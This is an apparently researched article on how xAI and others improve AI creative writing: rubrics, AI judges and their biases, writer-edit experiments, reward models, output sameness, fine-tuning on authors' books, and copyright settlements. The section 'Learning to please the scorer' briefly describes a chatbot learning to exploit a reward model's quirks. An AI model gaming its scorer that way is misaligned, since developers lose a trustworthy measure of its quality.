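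xAI also wants the scholars to help engineers design "evaluation tasks, rubrics, and examples". This is the clearest public sign that its tutors write the checklists by which a model can grade other answers. The January advertisement for writers mentioned designing tasks but not rubrics. xAI probably excluded creative writing from the scholars' work just to keep two jobs apart, since it was advertising for writers again by November.

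Meanwhile, Musk was looking for training material he would not have to commission. In August he told SpaceX staff that Grok would learn from the "sum total" of the company's information, including their own work, and that they would "effectively be the parents of the AI". Hong (2026) notes in *‘It will inherit your thoughts’* that SpaceX has not explained which records it will use. In September, Constantin (2026) reported in *SpaceX weighs buying data from troubled startups to train its AI models* on talks about buying the customer records of failed startups, and pointed out that a failed company in Europe cannot sell data it never had the right to sell. Records like these could teach Grok a lot about office work but seem unlikely to improve its short stories.

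The latest cuts, in November, affected a different group. SpaceX laid off about 60 people who worked on Grok Imagine, its image and video generator, according to The Information's *Elon Musk’s AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team*.

### xAI's claims about Grok's prose

xAI made its strongest claims about creative writing before it advertised for writers. xAI's *Grok 4.1* (2025), published on 17 November, called the new model "exceptionally capable in creative, emotional, and collaborative interactions". In blind comparisons with the previous version on live traffic, the new one won 64.78% of the time.

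One of the company's own examples is a reply to a user who writes, "I miss my cat so much it hurts". The older Grok said that losing a pet can feel like losing a piece of your heart. Grok 4.1 mentioned the meows you still expect to hear and a cat that wakes its owner at 3 a.m. for snacks. The newer reply is better written, for the same reason that the milk in the fridge improved the story about the hardware shop. Both replies treated the cat as dead, though the user might only have been away from home. But xAI chose this example. Another of its examples, in which Grok wakes up conscious, has servers "humming like blood in my ears".

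Grok 4.1 also did well on LMArena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote. Its ratings follow the Elo system from chess, which uses the Bradley–Terry rule on a different scale:

expected share of wins = 1 / (1 + 10^(−lead/400))

xAI called its lead of 31 points over the best rival model "commanding". Put into the formula, 31 points means winning about 54% of the time. Even that lead was brief, because Google released Gemini 3 a few hours later and took first place, VentureBeat reported.

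On Creative Writing v3, a test of short fiction, Grok 4.1 scored 1721.9, about 600 points more than earlier versions of Grok and second only to an early variant of OpenAI's GPT-5.1. On the ordinary Elo scale, a 600-point lead would mean winning 97% of comparisons. The test stretches its scale, so that figure is only a rough guide, but it is still far above the 65% win rate with Grok's users, which corresponds to a lead of about 106 points. The gap may come partly from the requests, since most of Grok's users are not asking for fiction, and partly from the judge, which on Creative Writing v3 is another language model.

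### How a model marks a story

*Creative Writing v3ってなんだ?*, a Japanese guide to the test, describes how a model answers 32 prompts three times each, for 96 pieces in total. The prompts target things chatbots do badly, such as jokes, romance, keeping track of where people are in a room, and strange narrators. A version of Anthropic's Claude then marks every piece against a checklist to produce a first rating.

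Claude then compares the model's pieces with those of similarly rated models. It picks a winner on each of nine criteria, including originality, coherence and the avoidance of clichés, and gives the winner one to five plus signs. A rating system related to Elo converts the results into a score, and two reference models with fixed scores of 1500 and 200 anchor the scale. Testing a model costs about $10.

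Because a model can be a poor judge, the test's designers cut long pieces to 4,000 characters so that they don't win on length, correct for the order in which Claude sees the two texts, and include criteria that penalise showy vocabulary and too many metaphors. They do not control for Claude's preferences, which may include its own writing and phrases that chatbots overuse. A preference for its own writing would help Claude and not Grok. If Claude also favours overused phrases, nearly every chatbot would benefit, and the test would reward the kind of prose that an editor is there to remove.

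Correcting for order probably addresses the smaller bias. Soumik (2026) tested five judge models in *Judging the Judges* and measured a style bias of 0.76 to 0.92, compared with a position bias of at most 0.04.

Surge AI, a company that supplies human judgments to AI developers, compared the same kind of automatic grading with the opinions of professional writers. The lowest rate of agreement it found was 43%, whereas choosing at random between two texts would produce agreement about 50% of the time.

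In one case, a user asked for a short story about going from high school to college, in the style of the novelist Rita Mae Brown. One answer contained four metaphors in its first five sentences and ended years after college, with a narrator who had a law degree and an ex-wife. The human judges unanimously preferred the other answer, from Google's Gemini 3 Flash, but the automatic grader chose the overwritten one. It gave Gemini three plus signs for avoiding verbosity and poetic overload, but gave the overwritten answer 28 across the remaining seven criteria, including four for following instructions. Adding a criterion against purple prose does little good if the grader rewards that style under all the others.

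Surge AI has a commercial interest in this result, since it sells the human alternative. Its examples are still persuasive, because anyone can read the quoted passages and see what the writers objected to.

This matters more for Grok 4.1 than for most models because AI models also judged its style in training, so a high mark from another AI judge may partly show that the two judges have similar tastes. Human votes avoid that problem, but Surge AI says that LMArena's users often spend only a few seconds on a comparison, which favours confident prose and neat formatting. Surge AI's own test used more than 5,000 blind comparisons by screenwriters, poets, copyeditors and other professionals. If each comparison took ten minutes at $40 an hour, the judging would have cost about $33,000, which gives a company that needs a score every week a clear reason to prefer the $10 version.

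### Grok after the posting

The writers who judged Surge AI's test found Grok too informal for much professional writing, though its tone suited casual emails. Grok also overused tropes and pop culture references. Judging by the other models tested, the test seems to date from around the start of 2026, probably too early for any Writing Specialist to have had an effect. The criticisms suggest xAI had reason to want editors.

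xAI has since promoted Grok mainly for other purposes. It pitched Grok 4.5, released in July 2026, as a tool for programming and for carrying out tasks more than as a chatbot for consumers, Axios reported. Google Cloud's *Grok 4.6* describes the August model as built for "coding, agentic tasks, and knowledge work". There is no known creative-writing claim for either that compares with those for Grok 4.1.

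A small automated test for bad habits such as clichés, purple prose and weak dialogue tags does show some progress. When given detailed writing rules, Grok 4.20, from March, scored 85.32% in NC-Bench's *Grok 4.20*, and the July model scored 88.97% in NC-Bench's *Grok 4.5 (Reasoning, High)*. But only the newer model could reason before answering, which may account for the whole difference. Following such rules is also only a modest part of writing well.

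No public evidence connects any change in Grok's writing with the hired writers, and xAI has not published a test of their effect. To run one, xAI would have to train two copies of a model, one with the writers' corrections and one without, and ask readers to compare the results without knowing which copy produced which.

### Other buyers of expert writing

xAI is unusual in hiring its tutors directly. Its rivals typically rely on large numbers of contractors from outside firms, according to Bloomberg. Surge AI is one such firm, and Outlier, which belongs to Scale AI, and Mercor are others. When xAI began to offer tutor jobs as contract work with no fixed hours, it moved closer to the usual arrangement.

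That change matters legally because American courts consider control over working hours, among other things, when they decide whether someone is a contractor or an employee. Employees have rights to overtime pay and other protections. A tutor who must keep set hours looks more like an employee than one who chooses their own. Workers sued Scale AI in 2024 and Surge AI in 2025, alleging that the companies had wrongly treated them as contractors.

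Surge AI and xAI also choose people differently. The judges in Surge AI's writing test had high scores for both writing and evaluating writing, based on hundreds of tasks they had completed on its platform. Those scores are a more direct test of the job than the credentials xAI asks for, but a worker may have to do a lot of ordinary tasks before anyone treats them as an expert.

Companies were buying this kind of work in Korean well before the dispute over mass-produced books. In 2024 Outlier posted an advertisement titled *AI Trainer* on an Australian university's careers site, seeking fluent Korean writers for freelance work from home. They would rank a model's answers, check Korean text for factual errors, and write short stories on set topics. Outlier listed both experience as a translator, copywriter, journalist or editor and enrolment in a humanities degree among the skills it wanted,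 so it would apparently consider students. It did not name the models the stories would train.

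## Experiments in which professional writers edited AI prose

For *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2024), researchers at the software company Salesforce, hired 18 writers to edit paragraphs by AI models, and recorded each change and the reason for it. xAI later advertised nearly the same editing work.

### Eighteen writers and 8,035 edits

All 18 writers had graduate-level training in creative writing. They included magazine editors, teachers, a poet and a screenwriter. Several were still students, so the group was probably less established than the people xAI wanted.

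To get realistic tasks, the researchers took 1,057 published paragraphs, 815 of them from fiction in *The New Yorker* and the rest from travel writing, food writing, personal essays and an advice column. A model turned each paragraph into a question that the paragraph would answer. Then OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Meta's Llama 3.1 70B answered the question with a new paragraph, averaging about 205 words. The researchers instructed the models to avoid clichés and ornamental language.

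Eight writers tried out the task first and described the faults in their own words. They came up with 50 labels, which the researchers merged into seven:

| Fault | The model's words | The writer's replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Awkward word choice | "seemed to hover" | "hovered" |
| Poor sentence structure | "his words slurring together like a sloppy melody" | "His words started to slur" |
| Unnecessary exposition | "cast long shadows over the desolate landscape" | "cast a long shadow" |
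| Cliché | "settled over her like a heavy blanket" | "Her mother would never come back" |
| Lack of specific detail | "a series of whispered concerns among his colleagues" | "Pain was Dr. Arthur Steiger's forte" |
| Purple prose | "a residue of weary resilience" | "She cried without relief" |
| Inconsistent tense | "began to drift" | "drifted" |

(The last example doesn't change the tense, so the writers may have used that label loosely.)

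Awkward word choice accounted for 28% of the edits, and the first four faults in the table together accounted for 83%. The three models had similar faults in similar proportions, and the writers' quality scores did not differ significantly between them. The word "unspoken" appeared in about 15% of the AI paragraphs.

Most of the edits were small. Writers replaced words in 74% of them, mainly deleted words in 18% and mainly added words in 8%. One writer, who also edits a magazine, was struck by the number of clichés and "histrionic descriptions". Others felt like robots because they kept correcting the same faults.

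Writers earned $100 for editing a batch of 25 paragraphs, which took about three hours. That is roughly $33 an hour, less than xAI's lowest rate. At that pace, the whole collection took about 127 hours and cost about $4,200. A single full-time Writing Specialist could do the same amount of work in a little over three weeks.

### Which version the writers preferred

The researchers also built an automatic editor. A model looked for faults in a paragraph it had written, then rewrote each faulty passage after seeing 25 of the writers' edits for that kind of fault. Twelve of the writers later ranked three versions of each of 200 paragraphs without knowing which was which. Three of them ranked each set, producing 600 rankings.

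The writer-edited version had an average rank of 1.50, compared with 1.99 for the machine-edited version and 2.51 for the raw draft. Writers ranked the writer-edited version first 65% of the time and the raw draft last 60% of the time.

The judges saw only paragraphs that were new to them. But they had all spent hours removing the same seven faults, so they were likely to favor text without them. The experiment also didn't include ordinary readers. The result shows that writers like other writers' edits, but it falls slightly short of showing that the edits are good.

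The automatic editor achieved about half of the improvement in rank, though some of that came from having seen writers' edits. For half of the paragraphs, the researchers also told it exactly which words a writer had marked, but this made no difference to its average rank. It could find faults well enough but was worse at fixing them. In one paragraph, a woman's irritation at a noise in the night turns into a "strange, disconnected calm". The writer added the thought that "she wasn't the only one awake at this hour", while the automatic editor put her in "a trance-like state".

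xAI asked its writers to label Grok's text as well as refine it. On this evidence the labels are worth much less than the rewriting.

### Turning the edits into a scorer

In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) used the edits to train a reward model, which scores text. They counted 1,282 edited paragraphs in the collection by then and used 1,000 for training.

Each writer scored every paragraph from 1 to 10 before and after editing. The raw scores were hard to compare because one writer typically gave drafts a 7 and another a 2, so the researchers adjusted each score for that writer's average and spread, then converted the results back to a scale of 1 to 10. A paragraph about someone waiting in a car in heavy rain rose from 3.3 to 7.0 after editing.

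Every edited paragraph then supplied four training examples. Two were comparisons, with the draft and the edit in either order, so that the model couldn't learn to favour whichever came first. The other two were single paragraphs with their marks. For these, the model converts the paragraph into a list of numbers, combines them into one predicted mark, and pays a penalty:

loss = (predicted mark − writer's mark)²

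If the reward model predicts a score of 5.0 for the rain draft, the loss is 1.7², or 2.89. Unlike a reward model trained only on pairs, this one also learned to predict a text's score on the writers' scale.

The best version used ModernBERT-Large, a fairly small model that reads text but doesn't write it. It beat versions based on the far larger Llama 3.1 70B. The researchers tested it on 4,729 comparisons from five collections. These figures are the percentage of comparisons in which each judge chose the "right" text:

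| Test | Trained scorer | OpenAI's o3 | GPT-4o | Pangram, an AI detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published author against AI imitation | 99.8 | 67.7 | 7.5 | 100.0 |
| Short stories ranked by experts | 80.6 | 85.4 | 56.2 | 72.6 |
| Drafts and edits from the same collection | 72.6 | 41.4 | 37.8 | 56.5 |
| Famous author against student imitation | 67.3 | 67.5 | 47.7 | 47.3 |
| Votes by the public | 51.0 | 59.6 | 55.4 | 48.4 |
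| Average | 74.3 | 64.3 | 40.9 | 65.0 |

Given a paragraph from *The New Yorker* by a writer like Alice Munro and an AI imitation of it, GPT-4o chose the original only 7.5% of the time.

The trained scorer's lead over o3 is less impressive than the averages suggest, because it comes entirely from two of the five tests. A scorer can pass one by spotting which text is AI, as Pangram's perfect score shows, and the other uses the same kind of paragraphs as the training data. On the remaining three, o3 averages 70.8% and the trained scorer 66.3%. So the scorer learned a lot from the edits about repairing AI paragraphs, but perhaps not much about good writing in general. Chakrabarty and colleagues noted that it had not fully learned to reward better human writing.

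General models have improved since then, at least at recognising AI prose. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) found in November that the leading models, asked a simple question, do about as well as specialised detectors. Judging AI prose is harder, however. When *Beyond Correctness* (2025) gave reward models pairs of texts that were equal in grammar, accuracy and length, the models' accuracy fell by 42 percentage points. Reward models that reasoned before choosing did better. In *StoryAlign* (2026), the best general model was again GPT-4o, which is now old. It picked the preferred story 66.3% of the time, and models trained specifically on story preferences beat it. No known study has repeated the editing experiment with the models of late 2026.

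### Picking the best of twenty revisions

The researchers then used the scorer to improve new text. They started with 100 drafts of fiction, nonfiction and product marketing by GPT-4o and Llama. A version of the model that wrote each draft, fine-tuned on the writers' edits, revised it 20 times, and the scorer scored every revision. Nine professional writers ranked the draft, the top-scoring revision and a randomly chosen revision that scored at least as high as the draft.

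One draft was about a novelist whose father had predicted his success. It ended by calling the father's belief "a compass, gently reminding me of where I've been", and the scorer gave it 3.30. The top revision ended with "I swear I can still hear him now." It scored 6.84, and the writers also preferred it.

Across all drafts, the top revision ranked 1.58 on average, the random revision 2.09 and the unrevised draft 2.26. A random revision was only slightly better than no revision, and about three quarters of the improvement came from choosing the top revision. A company with a good scorer can get better prose from a mediocre editor by requesting 20 revisions and using the top one, though it has to pay for all 20.

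The writers agreed with the scorer's preference 66% of the time, and 72.2% of the time when the two scores were more than a point apart. An individual writer agreed only 55% of the time when the gap was half a point or less, and 80% of the time when it was above three points. A small gap is therefore some warning that the scorer might be wrong, and a company could use the gap to decide which texts a person should read.

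### How much experts agree

A scorer can't agree with writers much more often than the writers agree with one another. In the 2024 rankings, the writers' agreement was 0.505 on Kendall's W, where 1 means identical rankings. Three people ranking at random would average about 0.33, so 0.505 is less than halfway from chance to perfect agreement.

Three of the writers also edited the same 50 paragraphs. They averaged between 6.0 and 9.4 edits per paragraph, and the overlap between the words they marked was 0.57 out of 1. The overlap fell to 0.23 when it counted only words they had assigned to the same category of fault. One writer would label a passage a cliché and another would label it unnecessary exposition, and often both labels were correct.

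Other studies measure agreement with a statistic called kappa, which takes out the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (actual agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

*Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) collects such figures for experts judging stories: 0.66 for theme, 0.44 for voice, 0.31 for character and 0.27 for exposition. The low figure for exposition complicates training a model on expert edits, since unnecessary exposition was one of the things the writers removed most often.

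Yet experts still agree with one another far more than the public does. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), a study of models trained on novelists' books, agreement about quality had a kappa of 0.41 among readers with graduate training in writing and 0.08 among other college-educated readers. If readers choose each of two options equally often, these figures mean that two experts agree about 70% of the time and two general readers 54%.

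If every pair of texts divided readers to the same degree, expert judgments would give a training signal more than twice as strong as those of general readers. The experts' 70% agreement would mean that about 82 in 100 preferred the same text, which gives a reward-model score gap of ln(82/18), or about 1.5. General readers would split about 64 to 36, which gives a gap of 0.6. The stronger signal is probably the best argument for xAI's plan. But the two groups have different tastes, so a Grok that pleases novelists may not please its users. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) grouped readers by the features of the texts they liked, without using their backgrounds, and found one cluster of mostly general readers and another of mostly critics and experts.

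Some earlier research found much higher agreement. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) cites a 2004 study by Baer, Kaufman and Gentile, in which experts agreed extremely well about the creativity of teenagers' essays, poems and stories. Teenagers' work probably varies a lot in quality, which makes it easier to judge than the versions of one paragraph that the Salesforce writers compared. As chatbots improve, xAI's editors will increasingly have to compare passages of similar quality.

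### Paragraphs, plots and other kinds of writing

An 80,000-word novel contains about 390 paragraphs of the length these writers edited, and it could still be a bad book after every paragraph was improved. Chakrabarty and colleagues acknowledge that paragraph editing can miss problems of structure and theme, which are common in AI fiction. According to *StoryScope* (2026), AI stories tend to explain their themes too much and to follow one tidy plot.

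Better material might improve AI prose more than better editing. In the 2025 study, the researchers compared short writing prompts of about 30 words with detailed ones of 150 to 200 words. With the short prompts, the models' median scores ranged from 4.8 to 6.6. With the detailed ones, the newest models reached about 7.0, while creative writing students got 8.6. The comparison with people is a bit unfair, because the researchers had retrained the scorer on paragraphs by prize-winning authors, all marked 10, and by published students, marked 7.5. But this can't easily explain why the same models improved with more detailed prompts.

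In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) had stories planned, written, and twice reviewed and revised, with either a person or GPT-4 Turbo at each stage. Stories by AI alone were rated more creative than stories by people alone (5.10 against 4.35 out of 7) but were much more similar to one another. Having a person revise the AI's stories made them more varied but less creative. When a person planned the stories and AI did everything afterwards, they were more varied and no less creative.

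The people in this experiment were members of the public who earned $3.25 for about 20 minutes, and the raters weren't experts either. A novelist would presumably revise better. Still, the result suggests xAI might get more from its writers by having them invent situations and plots than correct sentences, both of which the job allowed.

Research on longer work is still at an early stage. *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (2026) describes a model built to write whole books, but its main comparison of prose covers first chapters. The model beat OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on all seven measures and Claude Opus 4.8 on four. Claude was better at keeping a consistent viewpoint and making the opening situation clear.

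There is also little evidence about most of the dozen kinds of writing that xAI listed. The scorer's choices ranked first on average in nonfiction and marketing, though by a smaller margin than in fiction. Legal, medical and grant writing is much less like the writing in *The New Yorker*, and its editors have to worry more about false statements than clichés. None of the seven faults covers false statements. *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025), which reused some of the nonfiction edits, used a broader list that includes invented facts.

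The most comparable study of technical prose, *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Da Silva, Hazra and colleagues, 2026), analysed 869 sessions in which people with relevant expertise edited abstracts of computer-science papers, some written by the papers' authors and some by AI. The AI abstracts had clearer sentences, while the human ones were more coherent overall. Both differences remained after editing. Editors improved weak passages but tended to make strong ones worse, although some of this pattern would appear by chance because extreme scores usually move towards the average.

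When editors with a master's degree or more knew that AI had written the abstract, the share of their edits that restructured the text fell by 16 percentage points, and the share that only swapped words rose by 19. xAI's writers always know that Grok wrote the draft. If they react similarly, they will swap more words and restructure less than if they didn't know. The study measured quality with automatic statistics, not readers' opinions.

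### Why AI stories sound alike

Editors could improve every answer and still leave a chatbot with only one way of telling a story. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Flattening*, traced how this happens in OLMo 32B, an open model whose developers released copies from several stages of training. Each copy continued thousands of published stories from the same starting points, and the researchers compared the results with what the human authors had written. For stories from *The New Yorker* they found:

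| Who continued the story | Unevenness of topic changes | Variety of style across stories (human = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| The human author | 0.105 | 1.00 |
| Base model | 0.096 | 6.03 |
| After fine-tuning on model answers | 0.089 | 0.84 |
| After preference training (DPO) | 0.081 | 0.49 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.081 | 0.52 |

Unevenness here is the spread in the size of jumps in meaning between consecutive sentences, divided by the average jump. A human author may stay on one subject for several sentences and then leave it abruptly, while the trained model moves on at a steady pace. The emotions expressed also changed, with conflict appearing in 47% of the base model's sentences and 7.5% of the final model's, compared with about 20% of the human sentences. The final model also continued literary and amateur stories in almost the same style.

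Training calmed a base model that was melodramatic and erratic, which could be seen as good editing. Li, Zhu and colleagues reply that the final model overshot, ending up well below the human level of conflict, and that it least resembled the *New Yorker* stories, which professional editors had worked on. Their reply is convincing about the direction of the change, but nobody asked readers whether they minded it.

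Preference training doesn't always have this effect to the same degree. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that further fine-tuning on examples can move a model's variety towards that of the examples, whether the model started with too little or too much. Also, much of a base model's variety is useless. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) cites work showing that preference-trained models keep more variety when only good answers are counted.

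In 2024 the Salesforce writers found the same faults in three companies' models. By 2026 the sameness had also become partly specific to each company. The leading models that can detect AI text can also identify which company's model wrote it, and two of them did so correctly for 98% of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

Chakrabarty and colleagues saw the differences in how their 18 writers edited as a protection against sameness. That protection largely disappears if a company averages all the writers' judgments into one score, because the model is then trained toward whatever most of them will accept. Li, Zhu and colleagues suggest separate reward models for different kinds of writing. xAI's division of its writers into specialties would suit that approach well, if the company keeps the judgments from each specialty separate.

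### Learning to please the scorer

The Salesforce researchers used their scorer only to choose among revisions. Training a chatbot to score higher is riskier, because the chatbot can learn to exploit the scorer's quirks. For example, the scorer may give short paragraphs higher scores, since the writers deleted text much more often than they added it.

A fixed reward model also goes out of date as the chatbot's writing drifts away from the examples the reward model was trained on. Partly for this reason, *POLARIS* (2026), which trains small models to write long stories, instead uses a language model with a detailed checklist as the judge. It also adds human stories to the training for comparison. *UniCreative* (2026) has its judge compare two texts instead of scoring one, which, according to the paper, reduces the reward for padding.

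It is hard to tell whether such remedies work because many of the tests use another model in place of human readers. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), Claude Opus 4.1 serves as the "expert" that comments on a small model's short stories, and its scores for the same story typically vary by four or five points out of 100. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) evaluates its results with a model trained on Reddit votes and warns that agreement with that model doesn't establish quality as judged by people.

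*Creative Quality Alignment* (2026) fine-tuned a small model on only about 100 written explanations of human experts' reasoning. It reported an improvement on a statistical measure of literary judgment and no significant change in factual judgment. But the test had only 20 pairs of texts, and the improvement barely met the usual threshold for statistical significance.

The most reliable way to keep a scorer accurate is to have writers correct the chatbot's latest work and then retrain the scorer on their edits. A scorer trained on the 2024 edits is good at catching GPT-4o's habits, but a newer Grok will have others. xAI therefore has a reason to keep paying writers long after the first three weeks.

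## Training on authors' books instead of hiring authors

Novelists have already put much of their skill into their books, and a company can train a model on those without hiring anyone. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* tests how well that works. Its authors are the copyright scholar Jane Ginsburg, the information scientist Paramveer Dhillon and Tuhin Chakrabarty, who also led the editing experiments.

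### Imitating fifty authors

The researchers chose 50 admired authors, including the Nobel laureates Han Kang and Annie Ernaux, and a passage by each. They then hired 28 writers, nearly all from leading American graduate programmes in creative writing. Three writers imitated each author. Each writer received 20 samples of the author's work, a description of the style and a detailed account of what happens in the chosen passage, then wrote a new version of up to 450 words in that style. The researchers paid $75 an excerpt and set no time limit.

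The researchers had AI models do the same job in two ways. In one, they prompted GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro with the same instructions the writers got, which left the models themselves unchanged. In the other, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on the complete works of 30 living authors, producing a separate model for each.

Fine-tuning needs requests paired with answers, but a novel supplies only the answers. The researchers bought the e-books, cut them into passages of 250 to 650 words and had GPT-4o describe the events in each. They used each description as a request and the author's passage as its answer. The training data excluded the passages that the writers had imitated.

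Readers then compared a human excerpt with an AI one without knowing which was which. They judged either which was better written or, with the original passage beside them, which was closer to the real author. The readers were the 28 writers, who never saw their own work, and 516 college-educated members of the public. Together they made 10,920 comparisons.

### What the readers chose

The researchers report the results as odds ratios, which are easy to misread. When writers judged which excerpt was closer to the real author, they chose the fine-tuned AI about 74 times in 100, which is slightly under three times as often as they chose the human. The odds of choosing the AI excerpt were 74 to 26, or 2.85, and the odds of choosing the human one were 26 to 74, or 0.35. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of about 8.1, close to the reported 8.16. A ratio of 1 would mean an even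 split.

| Judges and question | Prompted AI: odds ratio | Share choosing AI | Fine-tuned AI: odds ratio | Share choosing AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writers, quality | 0.13 | 27% | 1.87 | 58% |
| Writers, likeness to author | 0.16 | 29% | 8.16 | 74% |
| General readers, quality | 1.82 | 57% | 5.42 | 70% |
| General readers, likeness to author | 1.06 | 51% | 16.65 | 80% |

(The shares for prompted AI are worked out from the ratios.)

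The writers strongly preferred their peers' prose until the AI was fine-tuned, and then mildly preferred the AI's. Given the margin of error, the true share favoring the AI after fine-tuning could be anywhere from about 52% to 63%. General readers already thought the AI wrote better before fine-tuning.

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports more lopsided figures for the same writers, who preferred human text to prompted AI text in 82.7% of cases but preferred AI text in 62% after fine-tuning. Those percentages match 124 of 150 pairs and 56 of 90, so Chakrabarty and Dhillon probably counted each pair by the majority of its three judges, which makes a two-to-one vote count as much as a unanimous one.

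General readers explained their preferences by praising prose that flowed and was easy to follow, while the writers discussed voice, syntax and the inner lives of characters. Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of the writers after telling them which excerpts AI had written. Many had lost confidence that they could tell good AI prose from human prose, and some doubted their own expertise. Some now valued writing more for the process and intention behind it than for the quality of the result.

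AI detectors also had difficulty identifying the fine-tuned excerpts. Pangram flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones, presumably one of the 30. GPTZero caught none of the fine-tuned excerpts. Among the prompted excerpts, writers were much less likely to choose those that Pangram scored as more AI-like, partly because they contained more clichés. After fine-tuning, this effect largely disappeared. Training on books that contain few clichés was enough to achieve this, without anyone marking clichés for the models.

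Computing cost between $25 and $276 per author, with a median of $81, including $3 to generate 100,000 words. At the rates the writers received, a manuscript of that length would cost $25,000. The $81 excludes the e-books, which could easily cost more than that, since ten titles at $12 each would come to $120. It also excludes the work an editor would do to turn raw excerpts into a publishable book.

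### How far the result goes

The models were competing with people imitating Han Kang or Ernaux, and no judge compared the models' writing with the authors' own prose for quality. The contest was also uneven, because a human imitator had 20 samples to work from, while the fine-tuned model had trained on everything the author had published. A gifted young novelist may also be worse at imitating another writer than at writing in her own style.

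The instructions already described what happened, so neither side had to invent much. This matters because weak material seems to hold AI fiction back at least as much as weak sentences do. The experiment shows that a model can write a scene in a famous author's style when someone else has supplied its content.

The sample of AI writing was also small. Each fine-tuned model produced one excerpt, which the researchers paired with three human versions. They report that the AI did significantly better on quality for 21 of the 30 authors, but each author's result depends on a single AI passage.

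Judges also didn't know they were reading AI text, and many book buyers would care. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon leave open whether judges would still prefer the AI text if it were labeled, though they point out that people might buy AI books anyway if they were cheap enough.

No independent team is known to have repeated the fine-tuning experiment. The closest outside support is a New York Times quiz from March 2026, in which more than 86,000 readers compared human and AI passages and 54% preferred the AI ones. The readers were self-selected, and 54% is close to an even split. Still, the result makes it harder to dismiss the preference as peculiar to paid online judges. The researchers also cite a New Yorker article in which established novelists struggled to recognise fine-tuned imitations.

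The researchers checked that their excerpts did not copy the originals, but *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) later found that fine-tuned models can reproduce long stretches of copyrighted books word for word.

### Bought copies and pirated copies

An American judge, William Alsup, has held that a company may train on books it has legally purchased, according to JURIST's *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic* (2026). He ruled in a lawsuit that the thriller writer Andrea Bartz and two other authors brought against Anthropic in 2024. Anthropic had bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings, scanned the pages and thrown the originals away. It had also downloaded more than seven million books from pirate libraries. Alsup treated training on purchased books as fair use, an exception in American copyright law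 that permits some copying without the owner's consent, but he did not extend the exception to the pirated copies.

His ruling does not bind other courts, and Ginsburg and her co-authors want a narrower rule. Copyright protects an author's sentences but not a style, so output that imitates Ernaux without quoting her does not by itself infringe. They argue that fine-tuning a model on one author's books to imitate that author should still not count as fair use, because the copies made for training lead to books that compete with the originals.

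Another federal judge, Vince Chhabria, accepted part of this reasoning in a case against Meta. He agreed that a flood of AI books could harm the market for human ones, although he ruled for Meta. He also thought well-known authors with a distinctive style would be the least exposed to that harm. The experiment suggests the opposite, at least for readers who don't know who wrote the text.

Anthropic settled claims over the pirated copies for $1.5 billion, and a court gave final approval on 20 July 2026. Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026) puts the award at about $3,000 per book. That is four times the legal minimum of $750 for ordinary infringement and a fiftieth of the $150,000 maximum. Authors gave up only their claims that Anthropic acquired and copied the listed books up to 25 August 2025. They can still sue over anything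 Anthropic's models write and over the company's future conduct.

Anthropic must destroy the pirated files, and it told the court that it had not trained any of its commercially released models on them. If that is right, the $3,000 is compensation for piracy and a poor measure of what a book is worth as training material.

According to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Bartz Class Counsels says payouts on or before Nov. 15* (2026), the authors' lawyers first planned to send settlement payments by mid-November, but the Anthropic Copyright Settlement website later listed the week of 23 November. *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins* (Faisal, 2026) reports that money arrived that week, at $2,203.56 per book, or roughly 70% of the award. Self-published authors who own their rights keep the full payment. For traditionally published books, the default is an even split with the publisher,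 which leaves the author $1,101.78 for now. The rest of the award depends on a final deposit of $450 million plus interest, which Anthropic must make by about 19 December.

Some publishers are disputing authors' shares for out-of-print books. Wizards of the Coast, which owns about 400 Dungeons & Dragons books outright, is instead giving its whole share, about $1.2 million, to the people who wrote them.

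### What each route pays the author

The other lawful route is to license the books. In November 2024 HarperCollins became the first big trade publisher to do this for AI training, according to The Bookseller's *HarperCollins and AI*. The buyer paid $5,000 per book for a three-year license, split equally between author and publisher. HarperCollins did not name the buyer, but The Decoder's *Microsoft offers authors $5,000 to train AI on their books* identifies it as Microsoft.

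Authors could refuse the deal. Publishers Weekly's *Agents, Authors Question HarperCollins AI Deal* (2024) reports that the fee did not count against royalties, and that the buyer agreed to limit word-for-word output and not to train on pirated books. According to Publishers Weekly, Mary Rasenberger, who heads the Authors Guild, had doubts about giving publishers half the fee but was pleased that HarperCollins treated the right to license as the author's.

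| Route | What the author gets | In return for | Did the author agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job at xAI | $40–125 an hour | New corrections and writing | Yes |
| HarperCollins licence | $2,500 a book | Three years of training use | Yes |
| Anthropic settlement | About $1,500 a book at the default split | Pirated copies already made | No |
| Company buys a new copy | One royalty | Scanning and training | No |
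| Company buys a used copy | Nothing | Scanning and training | No |

At xAI's lowest rate, a Writing Specialist would earn the licence fee in 62.5 hours and the author's half of the settlement in 37.5, so either sum equals a week or so of correcting Grok. However, the licence takes no work, and an author with ten eligible books would get $25,000. Few of the novelists xAI was looking for could have taken it, because HarperCollins offered it only for selected older nonfiction.

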